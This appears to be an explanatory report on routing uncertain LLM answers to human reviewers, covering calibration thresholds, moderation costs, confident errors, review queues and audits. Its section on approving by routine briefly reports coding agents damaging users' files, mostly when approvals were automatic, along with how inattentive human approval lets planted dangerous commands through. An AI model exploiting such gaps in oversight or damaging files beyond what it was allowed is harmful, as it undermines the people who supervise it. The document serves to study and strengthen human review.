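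The margin for chance makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 random divisions of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, and it met the target in 90.8% of runs. When they used GPT-4 as the judge and picked the threshold from the observed error rate, without the margin, only 47.5% of runs met the target. When they took GPT-4's token probabilities at face value and released everything above 0.9, 42% did. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, this last method met the target in 0.1% of runs.

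A stricter target leaves more answers for a person to review. The figures for summaries in *Trust or Escalate* show how much the judges could decide on their own at each target level.

| Target agreement with people | Cases decided without a person |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 85% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 28.9% |

Moving from 90% to 95% roughly halves the share that software can handle alone. A better confidence score would reduce this trade-off. Jung and colleagues improved theirs by running the judge five times, each time with a few example verdicts from a different annotator, and averaging the results. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers, this raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut the calibration error by more than half. They also tried cheap models first and passed a case to GPT-4 only if the cheaper judges were unsure. With five runs per judge, this cost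 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one run per judge, it cost about two-thirds as much and released slightly fewer cases without human review.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies to a threshold set on last year's benefits questions once the rules change. When Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change, labelling texts from some models and judging texts from others, they still met their targets more than 90% of the time. New rules or new kinds of question could be a much bigger change.

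They also assume that errors become more common as confidence falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that when GPT-4 was the judge, its agreement with people sometimes dropped as its confidence rose, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities or by the five-run score. Jin and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the guarantee.

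The guarantee holds if the team fixes its list of thresholds in advance and stops at the first failure. The software can then choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ. But a cluster of errors among the most confident answers can end the search almost at once, so that the software releases very few answers. If the team skips past the failure to a lower threshold that happens to pass, it loses the guarantee. To address this, Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank cases of agreement above cases of disagreement. They report that it ranks cases better and meets the targets more often.

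Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all released answers. If housing questions were rare, an advice service could meet a 90% target overall even though a third of its released answers on housing were wrong. In Jung and colleagues' data, annotators agreed with one another less on the cases the software escalated (82%) than on those it decided (90%). Some escalated cases are matters of opinion, which a single reviewer's verdict won't settle.

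### Escalation in content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, often in numbers that no human team could read. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combined several signals to predict when an LLM's moderation decision is wrong. The LLM answers with a single digit for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't cover this". The predictor uses:

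- the token probabilities of the possible digits, including how far the top choice is ahead of the next
- the model's stated confidence
- whether the model chose either of the two inconclusive answers

When an answer is inconclusive, Bachar and colleagues suggest sending the case to a senior reviewer if there is too little evidence, or using it to improve the policy if the policy has a gap. They left out signals from the models' written reasoning because asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident and worse calibrated.

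A simple regression trained on labelled decisions combined several signals and was tested on text posts and short videos. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the AUC rose from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93 with the combination. For GPT-4o the AUC hardly changed, and on videos the combination was sometimes worse than a single signal.

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the estimated loss from customers who leave. For GPT-4o-mini on text, they report that the combined predictor cut costs by 71% compared with the best single signal. But their formula credits each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the count of released errors and then also subtracts its cost. Readers can use the published accuracy scores to work out the underlying counts, for 900 decisions of which 150 were wrong, and recalculate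 the costs.

| | Decisions escalated | Errors among them | Errors released | Published cost | Cost with each caught error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | 117 | 33 | $132 | $207 |
| Combined predictor | 148 | 105 | 45 | $38 | $118 |

The combined predictor is still much better than the single signal. It found nearly as many errors with fewer than half as many reviews. Its saving is 43% over the single signal but only 7% over no review at all.

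The threshold rule explains why. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, it is worthwhile only when the decision is less than 36% likely to be right. Of the decisions that the combined predictor escalated, 29% were right, so the reviews saved slightly more than they cost. Of those escalated using the single signal, 65% were right, which is too many for the reviews to be worthwhile. These costs assume that reviewers catch every error they see. If reviewers missed more than about one in ten, trusting every decision would be cheaper. On videos, the same calculation for GPT-4o shows that escalation costs slightly more than trusting the model.

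These results don't show that a platform should stop reviewing, because they count only lost business as the cost of an error and leave out harm to the people who see the content. A higher cost per error would justify far more reviews. The published check on other cost ratios can't show how many, because its figures are inconsistent. As reviews become more expensive, the figures for GPT-4o-mini fall from 78 to 38 and then rise to 178, although the formula requires a steady rise.

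### Confident errors

A confidence threshold sends only uncertain answers to a reviewer, so confident errors go straight to the user. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often confident answers are wrong. Three small open-weight models answered about 6,100 questions on company accounts, such as how much a figure had grown in a year. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all gave the same result. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

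Agreement among samples can't detect errors that every sample shares. Among confident answers, the best single score based on the model's output did little better, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62 depending on the model. A probe on the model's internal activations reached 0.70 to 0.77.

Wang then assumed that reviewers had time to check 20% of all answers, and sent them the lowest-scoring ones. A random selection would include about 20% of each kind of error.

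| Share of errors sent to a reviewer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All errors** | | | |
| P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Output scores combined | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| **Confident errors only** | | | |
| P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Output scores combined | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Probe before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

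Every score was much better than chance at finding errors in general. For confident errors, the output scores found only 7% to 25%, about the same as random review or worse. Llama's figures were low because it had low confidence in about two-thirds of its answers, so these used up most of the review budget and few confident answers were checked. Probes, including one applied before the model had generated any of its answer, found 26% to 40% of the confident errors.

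These figures are the shares of errors that reach a reviewer, who still has to recognise them. If reviewers recognised half of the errors sent to them, the best probe in the table would lead to the correction of 20% of confident errors.

The probes were most helpful when a model had found the right figures but used the wrong operation, or had written a minus sign instead of a plus. But when a probe trained on one set of financial questions was tested on another, its AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the model's own output scores. On the second set, Wang had too few confident errors to establish that probes were better. A team would have to label answers and train a new probe for each task. Wang also turned off Qwen's reasoning mode and tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger reasoning models that most organisations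 use.

Second models also give high scores to some wrong answers. Pinocchio gave a score above 0.9 to 48 wrong answers out of the 1,953 it assessed. Many were plausible, well-written descriptions of pictures that the answering model had misread, so nothing in the text suggested an error.

A model could avoid some confident errors by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. One that guesses on 60% of those 40 gives 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 5% gives 2 and declines the other 38. Software can send a declined question to a person without a confidence score, whereas a wrong guess reaches a reviewer only if its score is low.

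## What the whole review process catches and misses

Confidence-gated escalation stops an error only if the threshold sends it to a reviewer and the reviewer recognises it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The threshold sends 200 answers to reviewers, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers reject 30 of those 60. The other 70 wrong answers reach users, 40 because no reviewer saw them and 30 because a reviewer accepted them.

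share of all errors caught = share of errors sent to review × catch rate = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

| Change | Answers reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught | Released unseen | Released after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Better reviewing | 200 | 60 | 70% | 42 | 40 | 18 |
| Better score | 200 | 80 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Threshold that sends more | 400 | 80 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
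| The same, with hurried reviewers | 400 | 80 | 35% | 28 | 20 | 52 |
| Perfect reviewing | 200 | 60 | 100% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Perfect score | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The share of errors caught is the share sent to review multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch, so a team gains more by improving whichever is lower. Here, raising the catch rate by 20 points catches 12 more errors, while raising the share sent to review by 20 points catches 10 more. With a weaker confidence score, fewer errors reach review and the order reverses. In Wang's test on company accounts, reviewing 20% of answers reached only 32% to 45% of the errors. If reviewers there caught half of the errors they saw, a better score would have helped more than better reviewers.

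In the table, sending more answers to review looks as good as using a better confidence score, but it doubles the reading. The extra errors sent to reviewers also have higher confidence scores, and they may look more plausible to people too. If reviewers catch less than 37.5% of the errors sent to them, the team catches fewer errors than it did with half the work.

In the example, if the reviewers accept all 140 of the right answers they see, they approve 170 answers, and 30 of those (18%) are wrong. Only 5% of the 800 unreviewed answers are wrong. A label such as "checked by a person" would therefore mark the less reliable group, because the reviewers received the worst answers and missed half of the errors in them.

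### Which answers to review first

A team with a fixed review budget usually starts with the answers most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that it should also consider what a reviewer could do about each one. They rank answers by

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*

where *r* is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily the available evidence lets someone correct it (from 0 to 1), *h* is how serious the error would be, and *q* is the cost of the review.

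If *c* is the catch rate and *h* and *q* are in dollars, a review value above 1 means the review is worth its cost by the earlier rule. A team without time to review every answer with a value above 1 would start at the top of the list.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of overstating what its source supports, and another has a 50% chance of containing a wrong number. With Park and colleagues' values of *c* and *h* for these errors, the first answer scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16 and the second scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the reviewer would check the number first.

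The test used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. One measure of what remains after review is the share of wrong answers left unreviewed. The other is the share left after repair, which counts an error as removed only if it was in the reviewed group and a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence.

| Queue, with 20% of answers reviewed | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
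|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

A 20% budget covers 144 answers, so even a perfect queue would leave 216 of the 360 errors, or 60%, unreviewed. Both ranked queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, but the queue ranked by risk contained about 43 repairable errors, while the one ranked by review value contained 102.

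No human reviewers took part. The second measure gives no credit for rejecting an answer that the rule can't repair. For a team that withholds rejected answers, the two queues would be about equally good if reviewers recognised every error. Part of the advantage also comes from the test's design, because the type of planted error affects both the ranking and whether the rule can repair the answer.

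| Planted error | Ease of correction (*c*) | Seriousness (*h*) | Left unreviewed by the review-value queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

The review-value queue left every scope distortion unreviewed. It would probably also have released the benefits draft that applied a deadline without its exception, which is a similar error. Park and colleagues prefer this queue, and it corrected more errors than the risk queue, but it left more of the serious ones unreviewed. When they weighted errors by seriousness, the share left unreviewed was 0.67 with the review-value queue and 0.55 with the risk queue.

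The values of *c* were set by hand, and adding 0.2 to both ratings behind each value removed the advantage (0.888 left after repair, against 0.881 for risk alone). A team would do better to measure how often its own reviewers catch each type of error. It might also reserve some of the budget for errors that are serious and hard to check, or send those errors to someone with more time.

### Showing the reviewer a confidence score

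A team must also decide whether reviewers should see the score that triggered the escalation. One experiment, from before LLM assistants were common, used an ordinary prediction model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from eight facts, such as occupation and education, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, people could keep their own answer or use the model's.

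Half of the participants also saw how often the model was right on similar cases. They used its prediction more often when that figure was above 80%, while people without the figure relied on the model about equally at every level. Yet their final predictions were not significantly more accurate. People were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people did worse than the model even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. A low figure gave them reason to doubt the model, but they had no better answer to replace its prediction with. Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

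A clinical study gives some evidence that low confidence scores make experts more careful. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with suggestions from an image-recognition system. When the system's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with it slightly less, and took longer, than when they saw no score. They all saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

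The results do not support the abstract's further claim that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. The rise in trust was not significant (*p* = 0.169). The evidence for lower accuracy is a drop of 1.5 percentage points (*p* = 0.020), reported alongside a drop of 8.7 points for low scores (*p* = 0.675). These figures would make the first estimate about 30 times as precise as the second, though the two are about equally precise on every other measure. The *p*-values were probably swapped. If so, the significant drop occurred with low scores, perhaps because those images were harder.

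The closest test for LLM answers is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). Each of its 192 participants received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. The table shows estimated acceptance rates for four displays.

| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
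|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each argument in a diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shading on each uncertain word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

No display reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and none significantly changed how well people told wrong answers from right ones. The researchers used typical confidence methods without selecting them for quality, so the scores may have contained little useful information.

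The diagram also discouraged checking. People who saw it opened a link for 32% of answers and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. The size of the difference in link use is uncertain because the paper gives different click rates elsewhere. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have judged reliability from the diagram itself instead of consulting outside sources. If so, showing uncertainty in detail can lead people to skip the checks it should prompt.

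### Telling the reviewer that the case was escalated

Even without a score, a reviewer usually knows that software selected the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of knowing this. Its 198 participants looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI system had left to humans because its confidence was too low. Each photograph came with the system's prediction, a note that the system had deferred, both or neither.

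People were right 61.9% of the time with the note alone, compared with 58.4% with neither message. Half of the pictures contained animals, so people could not have raised their accuracy by favouring one answer. The researchers suspect that the note made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, mainly by misleading people when it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were right on 42% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

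This suggests hiding the model's answer from the reviewer of a doubtful case. That is practical for a yes-or-no question about a photograph, but a Caddy supervisor without the draft would have to research the whole question. If the doubt concerns a single point, a team could hide the verdict and still show the sources.

Deferral had a less welcome effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each cause. For one group, the researchers replaced the system's wrong estimates with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the system was wrong or deferred, and comparable decisions made without AI.

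| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding a wrong estimate removed the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone had ticked a box confirming that it was not. The still-visible estimates for the other conditions may also have drawn attention away from the condition whose estimate was withheld.

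The message "this case needs review" can therefore make people more careful or push them towards a particular answer. Neither experiment shows whether reviewers of LLM drafts become stricter when they know software has flagged a draft.

There is some evidence that answers without a warning get less scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues' participants deferred to the model more when its score was high, which was sensible because the scores were accurate. After a threshold releases an answer, any check the user makes is the last one. An adviser who believes the system holds back doubtful drafts may read the released ones less carefully, but none of these studies tested that.

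### Approving by routine

A threshold can also escalate so much that people stop reading what they approve. The best figures come from coding agents, which ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

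An approval rate can't show whether users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who blocks every dangerous request and one who approves them all will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The 97% mostly reflects how people treat safe requests, and approving those is correct. The high rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, but they may reject a plan just because they wanted something else.

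To measure attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode. The experiment is still much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because it measures how people responded to requests they should have refused.

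Its counts also show that one safeguard may compensate poorly for another. People refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, compared with 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give an estimate of about 100 dangerous commands passing both checks, but 110 did.

Besides inattention, review can fail because actions are approved automatically or because requests are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users allow to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything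 in the script to run. The reports show ways that approval can fail, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A careful user who reads only the command could still approve something harmful.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. This matters most when software uses past approvals to decide what to allow next. Confidence-gated escalation can have the same problem. If a team counts every accepted draft as correct when it adjusts the threshold, the mistakes that tired reviewers accept will cause the software to release more errors.

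Reviewers don't always approve output routinely. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the replies that an LLM drafted to patients' messages, and nearly always edited those they did use. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking such notes often know what they said or did, whereas someone approving an unfamiliar command may not know what it will do. Omissions are hard to spot even in clinical notes, according to *For the record*, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

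### What an escalated case should contain

A reviewer who receives only a draft and a low score must first work out what might be wrong. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe a system for medication instructions that records which warning signals triggered the review, which parts of the text they concern, and what kind of reviewer should resolve them. For instance, the instructions would go to review if the drafted dose conflicted with the patient's medication data. They have not tested the design on users.

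For the draft telling a client that it is too late to challenge a benefits decision, an escalated case might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reason for escalation | In five attempts, the model answered "out of time" three times and "may still challenge" twice |
| Evidence | The passage that gives the deadline and the later passage on late challenges, both in context |
| Question | Does the client have a reason for the delay that the guidance accepts? |
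| Who can answer | A supervisor who can ask the adviser about the client's circumstances |

The supervisor can see from the reason that the doubt is about the verdict and not, say, the wording. Including the reason also avoids a deferral message with no explanation, like the one that clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have misread.

Showing reviewers evidence is the part of the process with the most experimental support. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that search results helped people detect false statements by an LLM, much as accurate links did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who saw search results also rated the system less favourably, so a team that judged the display by user satisfaction might remove the search results even though they helped.

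The question replaces a general request for approval with something the supervisor can check. None of these experiments tested this, and a supervisor who settles the question about the delay may overlook a wrong address elsewhere in the draft. The form should therefore ask for a separate verdict on the whole answer and include an "I can't tell" option, so that reviewers don't approve answers they are unsure about.

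### Audits and planted errors

In normal operation, a team doesn't see its 70 released errors, because nobody has checked 40 of them and the records list the other 30 as approved. The team can estimate these numbers with two kinds of test.

In a random audit, someone thoroughly checks a sample of the answers released without review. In the opening example, 5% of those answers are wrong, so an audit of 100 would find about five errors. That result would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%. An audit of 400 that found 20 errors would narrow the range to about 3% to 8%. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from user complaints, which mostly reveal errors that users can notice.

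The auditors must also be much better than the ordinary reviewers. If they caught only half of the errors, they would report a rate of 2.5%, making the threshold look twice as good as it was. They may have to research each question from scratch without seeing the draft. An audit is meant to measure what the threshold misses, and is an inefficient way to find errors. Checking 100 released answers perfectly would find about five, whereas ordinary review of 100 escalated answers would catch about 15.

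A team can measure the catch rate by planting errors. It adds drafts that it knows to be wrong to the review queue, counts how many the reviewers reject, and makes sure that none reaches a user. If reviewers reject 10 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the team needs to plant far more drafts or combine the results of several months.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. Changed numbers are easy to plant and perhaps easy to catch, but a test made up of them would be a poor measure of whether reviewers notice missing exceptions. Real errors found in audits are better material. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which drafts are tests.

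Planted errors are less suitable for testing the confidence threshold. Planting an error changes the answer to text the model did not generate, so token probabilities or agreement among samples no longer describe it properly. Only an audit of released answers shows which real errors get high confidence scores.

Jerry and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often the system escalates answers, since a change may mean that the questions or the model have changed. This doesn't work for a team that always reviews the lowest-scoring 20%, because its escalation rate is fixed. That team would have to monitor the scores, or the share of escalated answers that turn out to be wrong.

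A team can reconstruct the opening example from an audit, a set of planted errors and the reviewers' own records. The records show that reviewers rejected 30 wrong answers, provided that the team has checked the rejected answers and excluded any that were right. Reviewers caught 50% of the planted errors, so about 60 wrong answers must have reached them. The audit found an error rate of 5% among the 800 unreviewed answers, which adds another 40. The team can then estimate that about 100 answers were wrong and that it caught 30% of them.
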